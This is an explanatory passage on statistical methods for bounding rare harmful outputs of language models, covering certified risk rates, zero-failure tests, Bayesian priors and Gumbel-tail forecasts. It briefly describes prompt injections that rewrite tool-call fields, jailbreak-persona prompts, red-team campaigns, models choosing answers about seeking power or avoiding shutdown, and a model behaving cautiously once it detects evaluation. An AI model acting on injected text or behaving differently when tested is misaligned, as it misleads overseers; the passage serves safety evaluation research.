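Wadhwa and colleagues use a two-level certificate to extend their results beyond the tested prompts. They draw 300 prompts at random from a defined population and run their tree search on each. They count a prompt as risky only if the search proves that its probability of a bad response is above 10%, so undecided prompts count as not risky. Each prompt contributes one verdict, however many responses the search has explored, so correlation between responses to the same prompt does not matter. Repeating the search on a prompt would give the same verdict, so the only randomness is in the draw of prompts. A Clopper-Pearson interval on the number of risky prompts then gives a lower bound on the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.1. If the verdicts came from repeated sampling instead, some would be wrong by chance, and the interval would have to allow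 for those errors.

The populations combine ordinary test requests with adversarial system prompts, which consist of a jailbreak persona and randomly inserted sentences that put pressure on the model. In one population, the requests are for email addresses from the Enron corpus, a collection of emails from a bankrupt company. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of this population is risky for each of the five models. When the models continued computer code, the lower bound was at least 27% for every model and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. The models differed most when completing sentences that invite toxic language, with lower bounds ranging from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. Raising the confidence to 99% lowered the bounds by only one or two percentage points.

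These results also give a lower bound on the mean harm rate. Each risky prompt has a p(x) above 10%, so if at least 46% of the prompts in a population are risky, an average of at least 4.6% of responses to that population are bad.

The certificate can show that a model is often risky, but not that it is rarely risky. For Llama-3.3-70B on code, the search certified 155 of the 300 prompts as risky and 25 as safe, and left 120 undecided, so the true number of risky prompts in the sample could be anywhere from 155 to 275. The upper end of the interval limits only the share of prompts that the search would certify as risky, which may be far below the true share.

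The interval also applies only to the population from which the prompts were drawn. The code population consists of 32 requests, each in 128 adversarial contexts. For a claim about coding requests in general, the sample contains 32 independent requests rather than 300 prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that model cards could include certified rates like these, which a company adopting the model could recompute for the prompts it expects to receive.

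### What an average hides

Even a correct bound on the mean can conceal a serious problem for some users. If the overall harm rate is at most 1%, the rate in a group that makes up 2% of traffic could be as high as 50%, provided the model never fails anyone else. In general,

highest possible rate in a group = overall rate / the group's share of traffic

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents that act by filling in the fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and body of an email. An attacker can hide text in a web page or message to change those fields. Changing the recipient or payment account can do far more damage than changing the wording of the body. "Target" fields, which determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of the fields in the paper's data. A 1% limit on successful attacks across all fields would therefore allow about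 8% of target fields to be compromised if every successful attack hit a target field.

In a more extreme case from the experiments, on InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks, a filter with an overall limit of 10% let through violations in only 2.9% of fields, but these included every attacked target field. Rahman and colleagues instead gave each type of field its own limit and blocking threshold. With a 1% limit on target fields, the violation rate in those fields stayed between 0% and 0.3% across six models. With a single threshold for all fields, it reached up to 21.2%, depending on the model and how the filter weighted errors. However, agents completed fewer tasks with the separate limits. In the main comparison, they completed 9.9% when the filter rejected every suspicious call, compared with 27.4% under an overall limit and 35.1% with no filter.

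Separate limits also need enough data in every group. Fields that hold passwords and other credentials were so rare that no calibration set, the data used to choose the thresholds, contained more than 22 of them, far too few to support a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues pooled them with target and command fields, but the guarantee then applied to the pool, and credentials could again be worse than its average. The method can make its guarantees hold for all groups at once by dividing the permitted error among them. Clustering is a problem here too, because fields of the same type in one task may be correlated, so the number of fields can overstate the evidence.

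A developer who names the groups in advance can test each one. Protecting every possible group is much harder. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) proved this for prediction intervals in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. In their example, a doctor gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. Suppose the doctor wants 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, without assuming anything about how patients differ. They showed that essentially no method does better than aiming for 99.5% accuracy overall, which can make the ranges too wide to be useful.

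The same division applies to harm rates. If the overall rate is at most 0.02%, no group with 2% of the traffic can have a rate above 1%, whoever defines the group. This condition is demanding. A model that fails on 0.5% of responses in every topic would meet the 1% limit for each topic, but its overall rate would be 25 times too high for this method to show that.

Unlike the doctor, who observes each patient's outcome once, testers of language models can send the same prompt many times and learn how p(x) varies between prompts. If they show that at most one prompt in 10,000 has a p(x) above 0.5%, no group with 2% of the traffic can have a harm rate above about 1%. The prompts above the threshold contribute at most 0.5 percentage points to such a group's rate, even if they all belong to it and always lead to harm, and the other prompts contribute at most another 0.5.

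Population data alone give no useful guarantee about a single prompt that nobody has tested. Barber and colleagues explain that unless we assume outcomes vary smoothly between similar cases, the outcome could change abruptly at exactly the case in question. Angell and colleagues found such abrupt changes in language models when they tested paraphrases of harmful requests.

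## What a test with no failures can show

If a model's mean harm rate on the tested query distribution is p, and a tester draws n prompts independently and checks one response to each, the chance of finding no harm is (1 − p)^n. As with repeated responses to a single prompt, the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

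The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate for such prompts is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. With no failures on 2,100 prompts, the bound is 1 in 701.

The same expression gives the chance that a harmful model passes. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 passes a 520-prompt test 59% of the time and a 313-prompt test, the size of StrongREJECT, 73% of the time. A tester needs 2,995 prompts to lower that chance to 5%, and about 4,600 to lower it to 1%.

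The 59% is not the probability that a model which passed the test has a rate of 1 in 1,000. That probability also depends on how plausible such a rate was before the test and how often a safer model would pass.

### Weighing a clean result

Kaur builds an argument about the limits of safety testing on this comparison with a safer model. It starts from two hypotheses: the harm rate is either elevated, at p, or acceptable, at r · p. Kaur usually sets r to 0.5, because safety reports most often claim to have halved a risk. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean test is under each hypothesis:

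likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − r · p)]^n

After the test, the odds that the rate is elevated equal the prior odds times this ratio. For 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to about 44%.

The next step is to decide how small the ratio has to be. Kaur derives this threshold, τ, from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as costly as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds of an elevated rate are O, then τ = 1/(L · O). A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. The number of clean prompts required is approximately

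n ≈ −ln(τ) / (p · (1 − r))

Kaur's last premise is that testers can afford only a limited number of trials, N. Solving the same equation for the harm rate gives a boundary:

lowest certifiable rate ≈ −ln(τ) / (N · (1 − r))

If the elevated rate is below this boundary, no clean test within the budget can reach the threshold. With 100,000 trials and r at 0.5, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000 for someone who wants the odds to halve, and about 1 in 11,000 for the regulator. Kaur also gives the number of prompts needed for several claims, again with r at 0.5:

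| What a clean test supports | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound at 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the elevated rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
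| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A developer whose model produced no harmful outputs on AdvBench can therefore claim a tenfold change in the odds if the rate in question is 1 in 100. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, Kaur recommends reporting only the upper bound of 1 in 174, instead of writing that the test found no harmful outputs.

### A clean test compared with a single failure

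Kaur also calculates the likelihood ratio for a test that finds exactly one failure. In a test of 520 prompts, one failure and no failures are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 1 in 750. The failure is stronger evidence at lower rates, and the clean test is stronger at higher ones. When the elevated rate is 1 in 100,000, a clean test changes the odds by only 0.3%, while one failure nearly doubles them.

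That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because at higher elevated rates a single failure also counts in the model's favour. If the elevated rate is 1%, a tester should expect about five failures in 520 prompts from the worse model and between two and three from the better one. A single failure is fewer than either model would typically produce, so it favours the acceptable rate by a factor of almost seven, while a clean test favours it by a factor of about 14. Kaur notes that a single failure starts to count in the model's favour at twice the elevated rate where the two results carry equal weight. A clean test therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only if the elevated rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

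The comparison also applies only when the question is how often harm occurs. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain weapon design at all, one reproducible failure is close to conclusive evidence that it can, but a test with no failures is almost no evidence that it can't.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. One task was to detect that a new model has half the harm rate of an old one. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. When the old model's harm rate was 1%, the power was 19% for HarmBench (400 prompts), 23% for AdvBench and 59% for SafetyBench, the largest suite (2,100 prompts). Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. When the old model's harm rate was 8%, half of the suites had enough prompts to reach 80% power.

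Setting a limit for a single model is easier. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing. None has the 2,995 needed to do the same for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the same harm rates for all of them, so it does not rank the suites by quality. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe questions used to measure needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so the figures for these two suites describe what a harm test of the same size could detect.

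### The premises

The calculation assumes the elevated rate, and the answer depends heavily on it. Kaur took rates from published estimates and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the rates are contested and largely unmeasured, so Kaur does not claim that any of these categories falls below the boundary. The argument shows only that if a category does fall below it, larger benchmarks of the same type won't help.

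The choice of r also matters. A clean test on 458 prompts makes a rate of 0.5% ten times more plausible relative to 1%, but 0.5% still means five million harmful responses in a billion. The test needs about half as many prompts as the table gives if the acceptable rate is close to zero, and about five times as many if it is 90% of the elevated rate.

Kaur assumes approximately independent trials. Correlated responses make a clean test more likely at any given harm rate, which moves the boundary up.

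The calculation also assumes a fixed judge. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers would find a higher rate, possibly above the boundary. But a clean result would then be about borderline answers, and it would be informative about serious harm only if the rate of borderline answers predicts the rate of serious harm. Kaur points to the same condition in medicine, where a proxy such as a laboratory measurement can stand in for patients' survival only if it predicts survival. A judge that misses harm weakens the result. If it catches half of the harmful responses, a clean test on 520 prompts gives a bound of 1.15% instead of 0.57%.

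The limit of 100,000 trials is only a matter of budget. Angell and colleagues drew about three million responses from each model, though to only 313 prompts. With ten million independent trials, the boundary for halving the odds would fall to about one in seven million. But someone would have to check every false alarm from the judge before concluding that the test had no failures.

Kaur's boundary also applies only to tests that sample from the deployed model and count failures. Importance sampling can estimate much smaller probabilities with the same number of samples, but so far only for one prompt at a time.

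More trials help less if the model adopts a cautious policy as soon as it infers that it is being evaluated. All the clean responses then come from that one policy, and Kaur argues that together they can't provide more information about the model's safety than the policy itself does.

### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A tester can do better than sending a fixed list of prompts. Kaur extends the calculation to any testing procedure by replacing the two harm rates with the procedure's success rates, which are its chances of drawing out harm from an unsafe model (q₁) and from an acceptable one (q₀). The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

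Suppose an expert red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds of an elevated failure rate of 1 in 1,000 by the same factor. If the red team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns lower the odds by less than a factor of eight. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate against acceptable models.

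A whole campaign counts as one trial, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each one after reading the last answer, has run one trial rather than 100. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed, and without any information from the first. Kaur considers counting each prompt as a trial the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method.

The success rates in these examples are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Measuring q₁ requires a model known to have the dangerous capability. If a red team succeeded in nine of ten campaigns against such a model, the 95% interval for q₁ would run from about 56% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, with q₀ still at 10%, a failed campaign would lower the odds by a factor of two instead of nine. The success rate against acceptable models, q₀, is even harder to measure, because the tester needs models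 already known to be acceptable.

A failed campaign suggests that skilled people can't easily make the model cause harm, but it gives little evidence about rare failures that ordinary users might meet by accident.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers reached similar limits decades ago with software for aircraft and industrial plants. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a critical system installed on 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of failing at least once across the fleet in 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

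Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test such a system. If the probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take about 114 years. They make an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 16 days. A popular language model is very different, because even if developers run tests in parallel, a test as large as a day's use needs roughly the computing power of a day's use, and a judge then has to label the responses.

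Finding and repairing faults doesn't remove the problem, because frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini present test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, its estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply apply the old version's test record to the new one. The same is true of a language model retrained after a failed test.

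Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that testers can't verify the independence without the very long tests they were trying to avoid. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

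Developers who put a safety classifier behind a language model may also be tempted to multiply the two failure rates, which assumes that this model's harmful responses are as easy to catch as the ones in the classifier's test. If the model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the classifier missed one harmful response in 1,000 in its own test, multiplying gives a rate of one in ten million for harmful responses that get past the classifier.

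### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were actually 20% lower than the human rate, the company would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. More common events require far fewer miles. To show that the cars do at least as well as human drivers, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury are enough for injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash are enough for crashes.

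Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly how far Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would have to drive without a death to show that they have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with none would barely be enough.

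The evidence about serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its number of crashes that seriously injure or kill someone with a human benchmark adjusted for the areas where its cars drive. Its figures imply about three such crashes, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends only to about nine, so chance can't explain the difference. Waymo needed far fewer than 11 billion miles because these crashes are more common than deaths and because the difference is 95% rather than 20%.

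A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when the cars have driven farther. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Atlanta and Los Angeles. In Atlanta, its cars drove 8.6 million miles, and the human benchmark predicts about two serious crashes over that distance. Human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, the cars drove 67 million miles, and the benchmark predicts about ten serious crashes. Human drivers would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding them all.

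An outside study supports Waymo's results for less serious crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. Waymo's own estimate is that its rate of crashes with any reported injury is 82% lower.

Waymo obtained most of this evidence by deploying the cars, much as Kalra and Paddock expected when they suggested pilot studies before widespread use. A widely used language model produces responses far faster than cars accumulate miles, but its harms are harder to count. American regulators require driverless-car companies to report crashes, including minor ones, but a harmful answer to a private question may leave no trace outside the developer's logs, where someone has to look for it.

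### What prior evidence can add

For harms below the boundary, Kaur recommends relying on evidence other than clean tests, but does not settle how far we can rely on sources such as studies of a model's internal workings. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with a test. It starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates those probabilities with the test result.

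Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no relevant knowledge, whom they represent with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure,

chance of t more hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance that the next thousand will also be clean. The observer needs a billion clean hours to have an even chance of a billion more. If the formula counts prompts instead of hours, a million clean prompts give only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next billion will cause no harm.

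A different prior can change this answer greatly. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula raises the fraction to a power that is smaller for observers who put more weight on very low failure rates. With a power of 0.1 instead of 1, the same million clean prompts give about a 50% chance of a billion without harm. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong priors only if they have a scientific basis, and they doubt that a good record with earlier products is enough. Even if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion of it should give the next product a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

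Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use prior evidence without specifying a complete prior. An assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance a 90% probability that the harm rate is at most one in a million. The method then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits this statement. Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at exactly one in a million and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000. After n clean prompts,

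probability that the claim is true ≥ 0.9 · (1 − 0.000001)^n / [0.9 · (1 − 0.000001)^n + 0.1 · (1 − 0.0001)^n]

About 7,500 clean prompts raise this probability to 95%, whereas the rule of three requires 30,000 for a 95% bound at the same rate. If the prior is sound, the test does need fewer prompts, but the probability was already 90% before the test. For the stronger claim of one in a million, no number of clean prompts would raise the guaranteed probability above 90%, because the remaining 10% of the prior could lie on rates too close to one in a million for any test to distinguish.

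The method still assumes that the test prompts are independent and represent real use, and that the 90% rests on evidence other than the test. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that earlier work on a Bayesian method for driverless cars did not discuss where the prior knowledge would come from. They propose to derive it from tests of whether a classifier gives the same answer when its input changes slightly, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in use. This would be difficult for language models, because paraphrasing a request can change its probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

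## Forecasting the worst prompts from a smaller sample

A test with no harmful responses is weak evidence about rare harm, partly because it records only whether each response was harmful. One prompt may have a harm probability of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a trillion, but both will almost always pass, so the test result rarely distinguishes them. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same prompts by estimating each one's harm probability, p(x). Even if no response is harmful, these estimates show how high the probabilities are for the worst prompts and how fast the highest one rises as the sample grows. Extrapolating that rise gives a forecast of the highest probability among a much larger number of prompts.

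### How the forecast works

The tester starts with m prompts from the same distribution as the deployment prompts, and an estimate of p(x) for each one.

1. Convert each p(x) to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and can take any value, positive or negative, so every point on an extrapolated line converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
2. Rank the scores and estimate the survival S of each, which is the share of all prompts that score higher. The highest of m scores gets S = 1/(m + 1), the next gets 2/(m + 1), and so on.
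3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through the ten highest scores by least squares. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score that one prompt in n exceeds: Q = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert this score back to a probability: p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

The 2025 paper prints the formula in step 4 with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line above it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) restate the method with the plus sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

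Suppose a tester measures p(x) for 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has a harm probability above 1 in 100,000, one in 1,000 has a harm probability above 1 in 1,000, and the ten highest scores lie on a straight line. Between these two levels, −ln p shrinks from 11.5 to 6.9, a factor of 0.6. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

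| One prompt in | −ln p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 11.5 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.083 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.22 |

The fitted line has a ≈ −4.5 and b ≈ −15.6. With the sign as printed, the formula gives 0.99 for one prompt in 1,000, but the measured value is 0.001.

The model's harm probability was at most about 0.001 on every tested prompt, but the forecast for the worst of a million prompts is about 22%. The other totals come from the same line. About one prompt in 140,000 has a p(x) above 0.1, which is the behaviour frequency at that threshold. The mean harm rate is about nine in a million, and prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000 account for more than four-fifths of it. A test with one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would have had a 99% chance of finding no harm.

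The forecast depends heavily on a few values. If the level for one prompt in 1,000 were 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for one in a million would fall from 0.22 to 0.11, and if it were 0.002, the forecast would rise to 0.38. Jones and colleagues leave error bars to future work, so a forecast is not a confidence bound.

### What extreme value theory supports

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples. Its central theorem is that if the distribution of the highest of many independent values settles into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape is one of three. One is the Gumbel distribution, whose log survival is nearly a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues therefore call their approach the Gumbel-tail method.

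The theorem doesn't show that harm scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues support that assumption with an analogy to language model training, where the logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Looking for the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so its result might improve with n in a similar way. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but only experiments can show whether it works.

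The theorem also describes a limit, and a sample of 1,000 may be far from it. The highest values of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution approach the Gumbel shape slowly. One draw in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A straight line through these two points puts the one-in-a-million level at 5.38, but the true level is 4.75, and only one draw in 27 million exceeds 5.38. The forecast would therefore be too high if harm scores were normally distributed, and too low if their tail thinned out more slowly than a straight line implies.

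### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts against larger sets of prompts. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not been trained as assistants.

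Estimating p(x) by repeated sampling would have taken too much compute at this scale. Most of the experiments instead used the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence containing the answer, or a key word within it. This probability can be calculated exactly in a single run of the model, but it leaves out every other harmful answer.

Another set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Given these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Here, p(x) was the probability that it chose the misaligned answer.

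The comparison method, called log-normal, fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the sample instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
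| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned answers | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned answers | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The average error of 1.7, a factor of about 50, makes the forecasts look worse than most of them were. For dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Some of the probabilities were as small as 10⁻⁴⁰, where even a very large relative error makes no practical difference. In absolute terms, the average error was below 0.02.

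The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk for dangerous substances were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal ones 72% of the time. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal method. For behaviour frequency, the log-normal forecasts got worse with more data. Most prompts in a sample are ordinary, and a curve that fits them well can still be badly wrong about the worst ones.

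In the most realistic experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and a response counted as harmful if it contained the key word. The forecasts of the highest p(x) were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 when assuming that deployment would be no worse than the sample. When the highest p(x) was below 0.5 in the sample but rose above it in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

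The forecasts can also help testers decide where to search. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many prompts from a cheap attack-writing model and fewer from an expensive one. Following the forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

None of these tests extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in deployment means extrapolating by six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such scales, since the line only has to be somewhat longer on a logarithmic plot, but they could not test this. They suggest refitting the line during deployment as real prompts come in, which would shorten the extrapolation.

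They also drew the sample and the simulated deployment from the same set of prompts, and did not study what happens when users' questions change. All the prompts about a given substance came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably much more alike than real users' prompts. A small sample is more likely to be representative of such a uniform set.

### Predicting new wordings

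Angell and colleagues tested predictions for unseen prompts using estimates of the probability of any harmful response, rather than of one fixed sentence. They split their 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for the simulated deployment. Write F(τ) for the share of evaluation prompts whose p(x) is at most τ. Then

chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)^n

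The predictions matched the deployment set closely at various thresholds. However, the random split put paraphrases of the same requests in both the evaluation and deployment sets. A given request has only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of having all 25 paraphrases in the deployment set, so the evaluation set almost certainly covered every request. The result therefore shows that a sample of wordings can predict the risk of other wordings of the same requests, but not that a sample of requests can predict the risk of new ones.

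The formula also doesn't extrapolate. If no evaluation prompt has a p(x) above τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero, however many prompts arrive. Angell and colleagues say they do not rely on the limits of extreme value theory here. They suggest their estimates of p(x) could replace the fixed sentences in Jones and colleagues' method. This would be a substantial improvement, but they do not test the combination in their experiment.

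### Where the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, examined when the Gumbel-tail forecast goes wrong. The forecast requires the tail to stay straight out to the size of the deployment, and the sample to contain the kinds of prompt that will score highest in deployment. A sample drawn from the right distribution can still fail the second requirement, because a kind of prompt can be too rare to appear in the sample but common enough to appear in deployment.

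The forecast can be badly wrong for the assistant with trigger prompts, the earlier example of combined risks. A sample of 20,000 of its prompts would contain about 20 sensitive prompts, each with a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, and would have only a 2% chance of including a trigger prompt. The ten highest harm probabilities in the sample would therefore almost always all be 1 in 10,000. The forecast would then be 1 in 10,000 for any number of prompts, even though a million prompts would probably include a trigger prompt, which has a harm probability of 0.5.

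Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the error in the forecast of the highest deployment score breaks down into separate parts:

forecast error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

A positive error means the forecast is too high. The rank term is noise from random sampling. Apart from its scale, it has the same distribution for every model. With ten points its average is positive, because the highest score in a sample is, on average, further out in the tail than the position the method assigns to it, which makes the fitted line too steep. In the worked example, for a deployment ten times the size of the sample, the typical forecast would be about 0.03 when the true highest value is 0.016. This bias may help to explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. A different formula for the positions in step 2 would remove the bias but not the noise.

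The curvature term is positive if the tail thins out faster than a straight line, as with the normal distribution, and negative if it thins out more slowly. Using more than ten points reduces the noise, but the line then has to fit a wider and possibly more curved stretch of the tail. The occupancy term measures the effect of a rare, risky kind of prompt that the sample missed. It can only lower the forecast, and its size can't be estimated from that sample. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no other forecasting formula will do better.

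### Real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They took 85,601 English prompts labeled toxic in the dataset and calculated the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven openly available models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random samples of 44 prompts.

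The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the actual highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, the actual probability was 55 times the forecast for the smallest model, 5 times for the next and 246 times for the largest.

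These factors overstate the typical error, because they come from the worst deployment size for each model. A sample of 44 is also less than half the size of the smallest sample Jones and colleagues used. In addition, an offensive first word is not the same as a harmful response. Still, the result shows that the method can fail on real prompts even when the sample and the deployment come from the same collection.

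With larger samples, forecasts can err in the other direction. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated five scores for WildChat conversations, including the length of the response, and forecast the highest of 50,000 scores from a sample of 5,000. On average, the forecast was too high for four scores and too low for one. They think most of the overestimated scores have a ceiling, so the line keeps rising where the real values level off.

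For the offensive-word score on the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast was too low with a sample of 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Each forecast was for a deployment ten times as large as the sample. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding the same safety margin.

### Training the model to be predictable

To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the formula. Their training method repeatedly splits a large set of prompts at random into a small sample and a large simulated deployment. Each time, it forecasts from the sample, measures the error on the highest deployment scores, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce that error.

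A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, for example if its scores on sampled prompts rose to match the worst scores in deployment. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a prompt's score.

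They tested this training on a password game, in which a model must keep a password secret while users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On a small Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters, the training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The typical error fell from a factor of 57 to a factor of less than two. Training the model directly to keep the password, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

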